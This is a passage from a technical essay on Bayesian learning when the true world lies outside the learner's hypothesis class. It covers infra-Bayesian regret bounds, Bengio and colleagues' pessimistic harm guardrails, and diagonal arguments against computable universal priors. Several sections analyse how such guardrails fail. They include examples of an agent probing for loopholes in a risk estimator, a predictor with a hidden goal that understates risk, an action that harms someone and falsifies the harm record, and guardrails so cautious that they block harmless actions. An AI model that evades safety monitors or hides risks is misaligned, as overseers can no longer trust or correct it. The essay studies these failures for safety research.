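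A Bayesian who believes only this law still has to assign probabilities to the odd bits, for example by treating them as fair coin flips. This does little harm to predictions of the zeros. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalized form of Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict the zeros even if the odd bits are incomputable. The invented probabilities are harmful when the learner has to act on them. Bob had the right odds for both questions, but he lost money because he also needed a distribution for Omega's choice.

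People also seem to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. In the Ellsberg paradox, which Kosoy uses to introduce credal sets, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on a color pays $100 if a ball of that color is drawn. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but pay less for a bet on the second urn. No single probability for the second urn produces this pattern, because the values of its red and black bets would have to add up to $100. If the chance of red in the second urn is an interval from 40% to 60%, the worst-case expected value of a bet on either color is $40.

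An agent that prepares for the worst can still act, even though in the worst case it has a stroke in the next few seconds, because it has a prior over laws and averages the worst cases under each law. Suppose that under one law, with weight 0.9, a coin lands heads between 20% and 30% of the time, and that another law, with weight 0.1, doesn't constrain the coin at all. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is then worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = $18. If the agent instead considered only the worst outcome that either law allows, the ticket would be worth nothing. In the same way, a law that puts a low ceiling on the chance of a stroke lets the agent act despite that risk.

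*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the weighted combination a classical mixture and the unweighted one a Knightian mixture. If each law is a single distribution, the classical mixture is an ordinary Bayesian one.

Updating is harder than it is for a Bayesian. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent could be in either of two environments, to which it assigns no probabilities. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the correct side and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, its best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an expected 0.5.

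Now the coin lands heads. An agent that forgets about the other branch sees no difference between the two words, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it may well abandon its plan. To prevent this, the theory attaches to each distribution the expected reward from branches that didn't happen, which is 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second. With these amounts included, "heads" guarantees only 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan. The hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism are credal sets with these numbers attached to their distributions.

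### What the theorems promise

An infra-Bayesian learner still needs a true hypothesis in its class, but that hypothesis can be a partial law, which leaves some of the environment's behavior unspecified. Appel and Kosoy consider this a much weaker and more realistic assumption. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's hypothesis can include the physical laws and common habits that partly determine how other cars move, and leave the quirks of individual drivers unspecified.

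In their setting, the learner chooses an action on each round, and an adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true law allows for that action. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that someone who knew the law could guarantee. The learner's regret over T rounds is

regret = T · V − expected total reward.

This is a lower standard than the usual one in adversarial problems, which compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy says the approach requires accepting this weaker notion of regret. In her example of a city's traffic lights, nobody can say what the best settings would have achieved on each particular day, but settings that work well under the worst conditions would be good enough. Appel and Kosoy add that, in some environments with changing states, regret against the best action in hindsight must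 grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

By the weaker standard, they prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T in two families of problems, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. But their general upper and lower bounds don't match, and they don't address computational efficiency. That omission matters because their theory's main objection to Bayesianism is that the truth requires too much computation.

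Kosoy and Pathak filled part of this gap in October 2026. In their special case, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each law is a set of linear equations connecting an action to its average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of action and average outcome it has found possible. It chooses the action with the best worst-case score, giving less weight to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It repeats that action until the average outcome strays too far, then enlarges the ellipsoid. Because it has to do this only a few times, its regret stays near √T and its running time is polynomial. It never has to learn about outcomes the adversary doesn't use.

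The same paper shows that this case is narrow. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, or if the set of actions is a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best action is easy for someone who knows the law, but learning is hard. Partial laws can therefore face the same kind of obstacle as complete hypotheses, since a class can contain a true law that takes too much computation to learn.

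Experiments are at an early stage. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems in which the agent's actions don't change the state of the world. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. The agent chooses actions by their worst-case outcomes, so this result mainly confirms that the method works as intended.

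### How much the laws have to say

An infra-Bayesian class can easily include a true law, because "anything can happen" is always true. In that sense the theory escapes its own non-realizability objection. But that law guarantees only the worst possible reward. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every law in the class earns at least about as much as the best guarantee from any true law in it. A usable class therefore has to contain a law that is both true and informative.

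David Matolcsi has argued that such laws would probably need an infeasible amount of detail, and that the guarantees proved so far are weak. One of his examples is an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Suppose that the agent loses 1 unit when it is burned, and that it has no law about the rest of its day, when it could lose up to 10. The best it can guarantee is to lose no more than 10 a day. If it in fact loses only 2 over the rest of each day, it can touch the stove every morning and lose 3 in total. That is far less than 10, so its regret is negative, and no regret bound rules out the habit.

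To rule this out, the class needs a law that accounts for most of the agent's good luck. Matolcsi illustrates how this could work with a sequence of bits that is 1 at square-free positions (those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and 0 elsewhere. The agent loses 10 each time the bit is 1, and it can also take a pointless action that adds a loss of 1. About 60.8% of positions are square-free, so an agent that always takes the pointless action loses about 7.08 per round.

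The law "every fourth bit is 0" guarantees that an agent that avoids the pointless action loses at most 7.5 per round. The wasteful agent loses less than that, so it has no regret. If the law adds that every ninth bit is 0, the guaranteed limit falls to 6.67. The wasteful agent then has a regret of about 0.41 per round, and a learner with low regret can't behave like this for long. So a law can rule out this waste without describing the sequence exactly, as infra-Bayesians hope, but how much detail it needs depends on the stakes. If each 1 caused a loss of 1,000 and the pointless action still caused a loss of 1, the law would need 27 rules, one for the square of every prime up to 103.

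A catch-all law, such as "I lose at most 2 a day on average to things I don't understand", doesn't easily avoid this problem, because it has to specify the period of the average. An average over a hundred days fails in a world where good and bad spells keep doubling in length, like the runs of heads and tails in the earlier coin example. The agent can't test an average over its whole life in time to act on the result. Letting laws refer to the length of that life could also allow a law under which the stove burns the agent until halfway through its life and then turns things to gold.

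Defenders of the theory reply that a sensible algorithm wouldn't touch the stove, even though the regret bound allows it. A typical learner follows the best policy for some hypothesis that is still plausible, so it has no reason to touch the stove unless one of those policies includes doing so. This reply is reasonable for particular algorithms, but it relies on more than the theorem. Attempts to state a stronger requirement that rules out touching the stove have run into difficulties. With a rich enough prior, touching the stove may always do some good under some hypothesis, and the agent would then have to keep trying it occasionally.

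## What guarantees against harm need from the posterior

Infra-Bayesians prepare for the worst environment that a partial law allows. Some designers of AI safety systems also prepare for bad cases, but they take those cases from an ordinary Bayesian posterior. They want a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

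Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, has developed this plan with several groups of co-authors. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the Scientist AI, which has two parts. One generates causal hypotheses to explain the data, and the other combines their predictions to answer questions. The system is designed to have no goals and to output only probabilities, so it could serve as a guardrail for agents that do have goals. Its designers expect more computing power to make it safer, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct Bayesian answer.

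### Why an average can hide a danger

In his 2023 talk, Bengio described a robot in front of two doors, with two hypotheses that fit its past data equally well. Under one, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that picks one hypothesis at random kills people with probability 25%, because it goes left half the time and the left door is deadly in half of those cases. A robot that keeps track of both hypotheses goes right, because neither predicts deaths there.

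The posterior average is good enough for this robot, since it puts the risk on the left at 50%, but it isn't enough when the true hypothesis has little weight. Suppose an action is certain to cause death under the true hypothesis, which has 0.1% of the posterior weight, and cannot cause death under any other. The average risk is then 0.1%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 1% allows this one. Bengio raised this problem himself and suggested searching the plausible hypotheses for one under which the action is catastrophic.

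### A bound from the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned this suggestion into a theorem. The theorem assumes a countable class in which the true environment μ has positive prior weight w(μ), and it allows observations to depend on each other.

The proof starts from a false hypothesis's odds against the truth. Suppose a coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Heads multiplies the rival's odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and tails multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A fair coin gives each result half the time, so the average factor is 1. The same calculation works for any false hypothesis ν and true distribution μ. The average of ν(x)/μ(x) over outcomes drawn from μ is a sum of ν's probabilities, which is at most 1. A false hypothesis's odds against the truth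 can therefore rise on some outcomes, but they don't grow on average.

A gambler in a fair casino is in the same position. Someone who starts with $1 and never borrows has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this precise. For the posterior it gives:

with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of μ never falls below δ · w(μ).

If the fair coin has a prior weight of 0.9, for example, there is at least a 99% chance that its posterior weight never falls below 0.009. Bengio and colleagues also construct cases showing that no higher floor holds in general.

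The guardrail also needs a cutoff α between 0 and 1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and everything ranked above it. That total never exceeds 1, so every hypothesis with a weight of at least α stays in the set. If α is smaller than δ · w(μ), the truth therefore stays in the set at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does,

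true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set.

The guardrail blocks an action if the right side exceeds its limit. Like an agent with a credal set, it evaluates actions by the worst case over a set, but here the posterior determines that set. The bound holds simultaneously for all steps and actions, starting from the first observation.

A simpler rule works if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two hypotheses are identical. The posterior then concentrates on the truth, which has the highest weight after enough data. From then on, the guardrail can use the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. This hypothesis gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true one, because its product is at least as large as the truth's and its weight is no larger. But the theorem doesn't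 specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent draws, because its own actions affect what it sees next.

### The price of a rich class

The general bound requires α to be below δ · w(μ). If the truth has a prior weight of 2^−100 and δ is 0.01, α must be below about 8 × 10^−33. A prior weight this small matters little for forecasting, since it adds at most 100 bits to the log loss over the whole sequence. But it lowers the cutoff for α by a factor of 2^100, and each extra bit in the truth's program halves the cutoff again.

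A cutoff this low lets in a huge number of alarming hypotheses. Suppose the leading hypothesis has nearly all the posterior weight, and a variant agrees with it about everything so far but adds that the next action will cause a disaster. If the extra clause takes b bits, the variant has 2^−b times the leader's weight, and past data can't change that ratio because the two have made identical predictions. The variant is in the set if b is at most 106, which is about 13 characters of text. Naming one step out of a million takes about 20 bits, which leaves 86 for describing the disaster. Such a variant assigns harm a probability of 1, so the guardrail blocks the action. Waiting doesn't help, because the next step has its own variants.

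Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They acknowledge that some simple hypotheses may classify harmless actions as harmful and still be consistent with an arbitrarily large dataset. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. This could show that the mentor's own actions are harmless, but an agent is most useful when it does things that nobody has demonstrated.

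They also prove a weaker bound that avoids the set, which is hard to compute. This bound is the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior weight and the probability of harm under it, divided by δ · w(μ). With the numbers above, a hypothesis with half the posterior weight and a one-in-a-million probability of harm gives a bound of about 6 × 10^25, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

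The designer also has to choose α without knowing w(μ). Setting α just below 8 × 10^−33 assumes that the true world has a program of at most 100 bits. If the program needs a million bits, α has to be below roughly 10^−301,000. When someone at Bengio's talk asked how to avoid giving the right answers a prior of zero, he replied that the class should not limit the size of its programs. Removing the limit satisfies the theorem's assumption, but the longer the true program may be, the less useful the resulting bound is for distinguishing harmless actions from harmful ones.

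### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, called a bandit. In each episode, the computer drew a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s and gave each arm its own list, which the agent could see. An arm's average reward was the number of places where both lists had a 1, and each pull added random noise. The agent began with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updated the weights after every pull.

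If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the expected mean reward of the best arm, so the most attractive arms were also the most dangerous. The designers wanted to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

They tested several guardrails, each for 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps. Every guardrail rejected an arm if its estimate of the probability of an explosion was above a fixed limit. One used the posterior average as its estimate, and another "cheated" by using the true probability.

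With α close to 0, the pessimistic guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little, even when the limit was lenient. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected very little and the agent died often. The extra risk raised its earnings up to a point, but with a limit of 10% they eventually fell because so many episodes ended early. For middling values of α, the results were close to the plain average's, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The pessimistic rule did not clearly improve on averaging in any setting tested.

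Even the cheating guardrail let the agent die often when the limit was 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. A limit on single actions keeps the risk of a whole episode acceptable only if it is much stricter than the risk people would accept overall.

A separate run, in which the agent chose arms at random and explosions didn't end the episode, measured how often the pessimistic estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of α, the actual frequency was well above this bound. But a large α usually gave too low an estimate for arms with a true risk of 50%, so the high overall frequency came from the less dangerous arms, where underestimates matter least.

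The true list was always among the agent's hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing from the class. But the trade-off between safety and usefulness was already severe when the truth took only ten bits to specify.

### Whether a nearly true hypothesis is enough

If the class contains a hypothesis close to the true world but not the true world itself, the mixture still forecasts nearly as well as that hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues note that, when the data are independent, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. A guardrail based on these hypotheses depends on their estimates of harm, which can be inaccurate even when the divergence is small.

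Consider a warehouse robot that finds a person in its path once in 10,000 steps. If it keeps moving, it injures the person with probability 1%. A model of the warehouse is exactly right about everything else but puts this probability at 0.0001%. When the situation arises, the KL divergence is

0.01 · ln (0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln (0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Averaged over all steps, the divergence is only about 8 × 10^−6 nats per step. By the usual measure this is an excellent model, but it understates the risk to people 10,000-fold. A guardrail that blocked risks above 0.1% should stop the robot every time, and with this model it never would.

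A richer class would include a corrected version of the model. Suppose the correction takes 50 extra bits, or about 35 nats. The corrected version overtakes the original after about 4.2 million steps on average, by which time the robot has met about 420 people and injured about four of them. The evidence for the correction comes mainly from these injuries, so it arrives too late if the harm is a catastrophe that can happen only once.

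The pessimistic guardrail does better here, because it doesn't require the corrected version to dominate the posterior first. If α is below about 10^−15, that version is in the set from the start. The set doesn't even have to contain the truth, only some hypothesis that is at least as pessimistic as the truth about the action in question.

But that hypothesis also has to stay in the set, and the theorem guarantees this only for the true hypothesis. Suppose the class contains two models of the warehouse, with equal prior weights. Model A is the one above, which is exact except about injuries. Model B has the right probability of injury but is slightly worse at predicting ordinary events, such as when packages arrive, which adds 10^−5 nats per step to its log loss. A's errors add only about 8.2 × 10^−6 nats per step, so the posterior comes to favor A. After about 41 million steps, B typically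 drops out of the set even if α is 8 × 10^−33. By then the robot has injured about 41 people, whereas the expected number under A is 0.004.

This happens because log loss treats errors about injuries and errors about packages alike. A universal mixture also contains a model that combines A's package forecasts with B's injury forecasts, which would beat both A and B. A class that runs on a real computer would need to contain such a combination for every rare danger that matters.

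The average divergence also depends on how often the situation comes up. An agent that looks for ways past the guardrail may discover that proposals to drive towards people always pass. If it then seeks out such situations at every step, it causes an injury about once in 100 steps, while the model predicts one in a million. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

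### Dangers that leave no trace in the data

Two hypotheses can also make identical predictions about all the data and still differ about harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a pair in which the harm variable means that harm has occurred under one hypothesis, and that someone or something has recorded harm under the other. As long as the recording system works, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the data never change the odds between them. But they make different predictions about harm for an action that would hurt someone and also falsify the record.

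If the recording system fails, the data favor the wrong hypothesis. Suppose that after a certain harm, the first hypothesis gives a clean record a probability of 1%, while the second gives it nearly 100%. Each falsified record divides the first hypothesis's odds by about 100. If the two hypotheses start with equal probability, seventeen such records push the first below a cutoff of 8 × 10^−33.

The paper's remedy is to prevent the first failure. With a small enough α, both hypotheses are very likely to remain in the set until then. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the record as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This is a sensible use of pessimism, but it depends on a small α, which brings back the problem of overcaution.

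Actions that nobody takes create a similar gap. Dominance covers only the results of actions the agent took, so the odds about an untried action can stay where the prior put them, as with the unopened valve. Bengio made the same point about causes in his talk, saying that even infinite data leaves several hypotheses possible because people can't intervene on some things, such as the sun.

The prior can even stop an agent from ever gathering the evidence that would show the prior is wrong. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for agents that maximize expected reward under a universal mixture. For any computable policy, they showed how to choose the mixture's weights so that the agent follows that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small level fixed in advance. The weights favor environments in which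 any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever.

For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and an agent expects 0.5 per step if it stays in its room. If 90% of the weight is on "leaving the room ends all reward", the expected reward from leaving is at most 0.1 per step, so the agent stays. It never gets evidence against this belief, so the belief keeps its weight. Yet the mixture gives every computable environment a positive weight, and its forecasts of what happens inside the room may be excellent. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

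A guardrail that blocks alarming actions works similarly, though its caution is deliberate. It prevents harm when the alarm is true, but when the alarm is false, the agent may never collect the data that would show this. And if the prior gives too little weight to a real danger in an untried action, the agent may get its first evidence of the danger by causing the harm.

### Promising less than safety in the real world

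Bengio and colleagues would like to drop the requirement that a single hypothesis with positive weight correctly models everything. They list this as an open problem, partly because a full explanation of the data would be too large to compute with. They suggest bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before they do something risky. These partial explanations resemble the partial laws of infra-Bayesianism, but the 2024 paper doesn't derive such a bound.

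Bengio had proposed a different way to weaken the guarantee in his talk. A neural network that samples hypotheses may miss the true one, and nobody can check all the possibilities. But designers could try to make sure it covers every explanation that people have written down. The guarantee would then be that no human would have found the action outrageously dangerous. Bengio admitted that the action could still be very dangerous in a way that no human foresaw.

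Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also prove a weaker guarantee. They distinguish the true distribution P\*, the posterior P_n that an ideal Bayesian would have after n observations, and the trained predictor Q, a neural network that approximates P_n. Their guarantee compares Q with P_n and does not cover P\*.

The danger they have in mind is a network with a hidden goal. Such a network might answer most questions well but understate the risk of certain actions, so that a harmful plan gets past the guardrail. Their guardrail withholds an answer if Q predicts that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln (p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a system-wide limit, according to P_n. The theorem is

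probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

When predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the important question is whether C and R are small.

For R, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, for example, would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only 10 to the power −20,000 of them would make all 10,000. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. For C, the argument is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards dangerous answers.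 Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that fails to find any can't confirm it.

This approach has three advantages. The theorem doesn't require the truth to have any prior weight, so the non-realizability objection doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't need a cutoff that shrinks as the world gets more complex. Moving Q closer to P_n takes more computing power, not more data, so coping with new situations becomes an optimization problem.

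The theorem doesn't protect against errors in the posterior. If P_n puts the warehouse robot's risk of injuring someone at 0.0001%, a predictor that repeats this figure matches its target perfectly. Any injuries the robot causes don't make the predictor dangerous under the paper's definition, which measures harm by P_n. The paper acknowledges that P_n "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". It also leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, and treats uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power as out of scope.

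A false posterior can also produce the pattern of errors that the argument for R treats as rare. If P_n underestimates how much gradual influence can harm vulnerable people, a predictor that matches P_n may misjudge all 10,000 of the chatbot's messages. One false belief would cause all of these errors, without any hidden goal or coordination.

Even when safety is judged by P_n, it requires a further assumption, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time and many small increases in risk can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added, the chance of harm would rise from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume, or check for each deployment, that an ideal guardrail using P_n would keep the total within the limit.

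### Where realizability returns

The same paper argues separately that the predictor will be accurate, and this argument again assumes realizability. The class must contain at least one correct causal model, meaning one that gives exactly P\* when the prior is conditioned on it, and every model in the class must have positive prior weight. The paper's reason for expecting the class to contain a correct model is that models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length, which, by the Church–Turing thesis, covers every known scientific model. Defenders of the universal mixture give the same argument that their class contains the truth.

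The accuracy argument also requires that the data become increasingly informative about the true causal structure, and that no adversary has selected them to steer the predictions. Finally, every mechanism that governs the future must have operated in the past. This last assumption is reasonable for the laws of physics but harder to check for the effects of a new technology, since the relevant mechanism may have operated before without appearing in any record.

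Even if all of this holds, the result covers only typical questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that after any finite amount of training, there may be rare questions on which Q is overconfident. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that failed when experiments tested them in new conditions. The question about the person in the robot's path is rare in this way, so a small average error between Q and P_n may hide an understated risk, just as a small average error between P_n and the world may.

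The irreflexivity argument, that a learner can't have hypotheses that take more computation than it does, also applies differently here. P_n is an ideal that nobody has to calculate, so its class can include worlds that take far more computation than Q. This makes it easier to include the true world than it is for a mixture that has to run. But Q is the system that checks actions, and it still has to approximate the predictions of models it can't simulate.

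## Whether a computable mixture can cover every computable world

The universal mixture covers every computable world, as its defenders say, but its critics are right that nobody can run it. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam connected these facts with a short argument that no predictor covering every computable world can be computable.

### What a computer can find out about the mixture

Equivalently, the universal mixture M(x) is the probability that a universal machine prints a string beginning with x when random coin flips supply its program. A program of ℓ bits that prints x contributes 2^−ℓ to this probability. A computer can therefore run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^−ℓ whenever one finishes printing x. The running total only rises, and it approaches M(x). But nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion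 steps may still print x later.

Forecasts are even harder to compute, because the probability that heads comes next is M(x followed by heads) divided by M(x), and both numbers rise during the search. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 10 millionths to M(x), and 9 of those come from programs that continue with heads. The estimate for heads is then 90%. If a slow 16-bit program now finishes printing x and continues with tails, it adds another 15 millionths, and the estimate falls to 36%. The estimates eventually converge to the right value, but an observer cannot tell when they are close.

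Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, sort the versions of the mixture by what a program can do with them:

| Level | What a program can produce |
|---|---|
| Computable | the value, to any accuracy requested |
| Lower semicomputable | rising estimates that approach the value, with an unknown error |
| Limit computable | estimates that approach the value from any direction, with an unknown error |

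M(x) is lower semicomputable, but its forecasts are only limit computable. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit computable to be useful, because an ordinary computer can't approximate anything beyond that level.

Small changes to the mixture can make it no longer limit computable. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more, so M's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Solomonoff rescaled them to add up to 1, which keeps the forecasts limit computable. Removing those programs instead requires knowing which programs go on printing forever, and for some universal machines the resulting mixture is not limit computable.

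Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the same is true by default of AIXI, an agent that maximizes expected reward under the universal mixture. One difficulty is that picking the best action can require deciding whether two actions have exactly equal values, which no finite series of estimates can establish. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable.

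### The diagonal argument

Someone could stop the search for programs after a fixed time and use the estimates found so far. The result would be a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor.

The argument uses a sequence in which every flip is an outcome to which p assigned a probability of at most one half, so p does no better than guessing. A program generates this diagonal sequence by computing p's forecast for the first flip, choosing the less likely outcome (or tails if the two are equal), feeding the result back into p, and repeating this for every later flip. (If the program can only approximate p's probabilities, it may sometimes choose an outcome with a probability slightly above one half, but the argument still works.) The sequence is computable because its program consists of p's program and a few extra lines.

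On this sequence, p never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half, so its probability for the first n flips is at most 2^−n. Suppose p is a mixture that gives the world producing this sequence a prior weight of one in a million. By dominance, p's probability for the first n flips is never below one in a million. But after 20 flips it is at most 2^−20, slightly less than one in a million. Any other positive weight leads to the same contradiction after enough flips. So no computable mixture gives positive weight to every computable world, and no computable predictor of any kind converges to the truth in all of them.

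For Laplace's rule of succession, the diagonal sequence alternates between tails and heads. The rule starts by giving each outcome a probability of one half, so the first flip is tails. It then gives tails a probability of two thirds, so the second flip is heads, which brings both probabilities back to one half, and the pattern repeats. A designer could add this alternating sequence to the class with half the prior weight, but the new mixture has its own diagonal sequence, which begins with heads, tails, tails, heads and alternates from there.

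M can cover every computable world despite the diagonal argument, because M is incomputable and so its own diagonal sequence is not a computable world. A more powerful computer wouldn't remove the obstacle. A machine with a halting oracle could compute M's forecasts, but it could also generate M's diagonal sequence, which M doesn't cover. A larger mixture could cover every world that such machines generate, but the machines couldn't compute its forecasts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same obstacle arises for every deterministic oracle.

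A predictor can do very badly on its diagonal sequence even when the sequence is simple. If p's program has 10,000 bits, the sequence's program is only slightly longer, so M's total loss on the sequence is at most a little over 10,000 bits. After a million flips, p's total loss is at least a million bits.

A defender might answer that such sequences are contrived, since the weather isn't generated by running a forecaster's code and reversing its predictions. This is reasonable for a rich predictor, because generating its diagonal sequence usually takes about as much computation as generating its forecasts, so one is unlikely to turn up by accident. But a simple predictor can fail on ordinary sequences, as Laplace's rule does on simple alternation. The answer also fails when an opponent can run the predictor, as Omega could in the betting game.

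### Mixtures with a time limit

A designer who can't cover every computable world can still cover those that take little computation to simulate. A time-bounded mixture includes only programs up to a certain length and runs each for at most a certain number of steps per symbol.

A mixture of all 2^40 (about 1.1 × 10^12) programs of 40 bits, each allowed a million steps per symbol, takes about 10^18 steps to produce a single forecast. A computer that performs a billion steps per second can run one of these programs for one symbol in a millisecond, but it needs about 35 years to produce the mixture's forecast. A computer a billion times faster would need about a second.

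Forty bits is only five characters of text, and each extra bit doubles the computing time. With 100-bit programs, the faster computer would take 40 billion years per symbol. Dividing the time unequally doesn't help much. If each program's share of the steps is proportional to its prior weight, the total must still reach around 10^18 steps before a 40-bit program gets its million.

This mixture is about a trillion times slower than any of its members, so it lies far outside its own class. But it is slow because it runs every program separately, and some mixtures can be computed without doing that, as Laplace's can with the rule of succession.

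The diagonal argument limits how much a shortcut can save. Suppose a predictor covers every world with a program of up to a million bits that takes up to a million steps per symbol. The predictor's diagonal sequence needs only slightly more bits and steps than the predictor does, and it can't be one of the covered worlds. The predictor must therefore have a program of at least roughly a million bits or take at least roughly a million steps per symbol, so if its program is short, it has to be slow. Laplace's rule can be both short and fast because its class is too narrow to include alternating sequences.

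Within its limits, the time-bounded mixture keeps the usual guarantees. With equal weights on the 2^40 programs, its total log loss is never more than 40 bits above that of the best one, whatever the data. But a world that contains another learner needing as much computation as the mixture is outside those limits. Suppose two copies of the mixture play matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each copy models its opponent as a program that takes a million steps per move, but the opponent actually takes 10^18. Giving both players faster computers doesn't close the gap. The critics' irreflexivity argument is that the same problem arises when the world contains the learner itself.

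### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth has used the diagonal argument to show that two standard defences of the universal mixture conflict. Critics object that the prior depends arbitrarily on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that any two universal mixtures come to agree as data accumulate. Defenders also answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that people can use computable approximations, but these approximations don't always come to agree.

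Universal mixtures agree in the long run because they dominate each other, but computable approximations may not agree. Each approximation assigns probability zero to the infinite sequence built by diagonalizing against it, and another approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability.

Two computable predictors illustrate the problem: Laplace's rule, and a mixture that gives 99% of its weight to Laplace's rule and 1% to strict alternation. If the flips alternate, then after 20 flips the mixture assigns more than 99.99% probability to the next flip continuing the pattern, while Laplace's rule still assigns about one half. This gap remains for as long as the flips alternate.

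Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a general version of this in 2018. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another gives probability zero, it must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two to maximal disagreement. In the coin example, this happens if the flips alternate forever, which has an initial probability of 1% under the mixture. As the alternating flips accumulate, that probability approaches 1, while under Laplace's rule it stays at zero.

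Defenders of the universal prior could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. But then all the acceptable approximations would rule out some of the same computable sequences, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Defenders could also say that the universal mixture is their real prior and that an approximation is only a tool for reporting it, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior it can't compute.

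His argument refutes the claim that a machine could use a universal prior free of arbitrary choices. It is weaker against someone who only wants good forecasts, because two time-bounded mixtures built on different universal machines may share many hypotheses, and if one of those is true, both mixtures converge to it. But the designer still has to defend the choice of machine and time limit, because more data may never correct a bad choice.

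### Reflective oracles

The problem of two equal players predates the work on AI. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come to play something close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The proof assumes that each player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other players' actual strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose priors cover the class.

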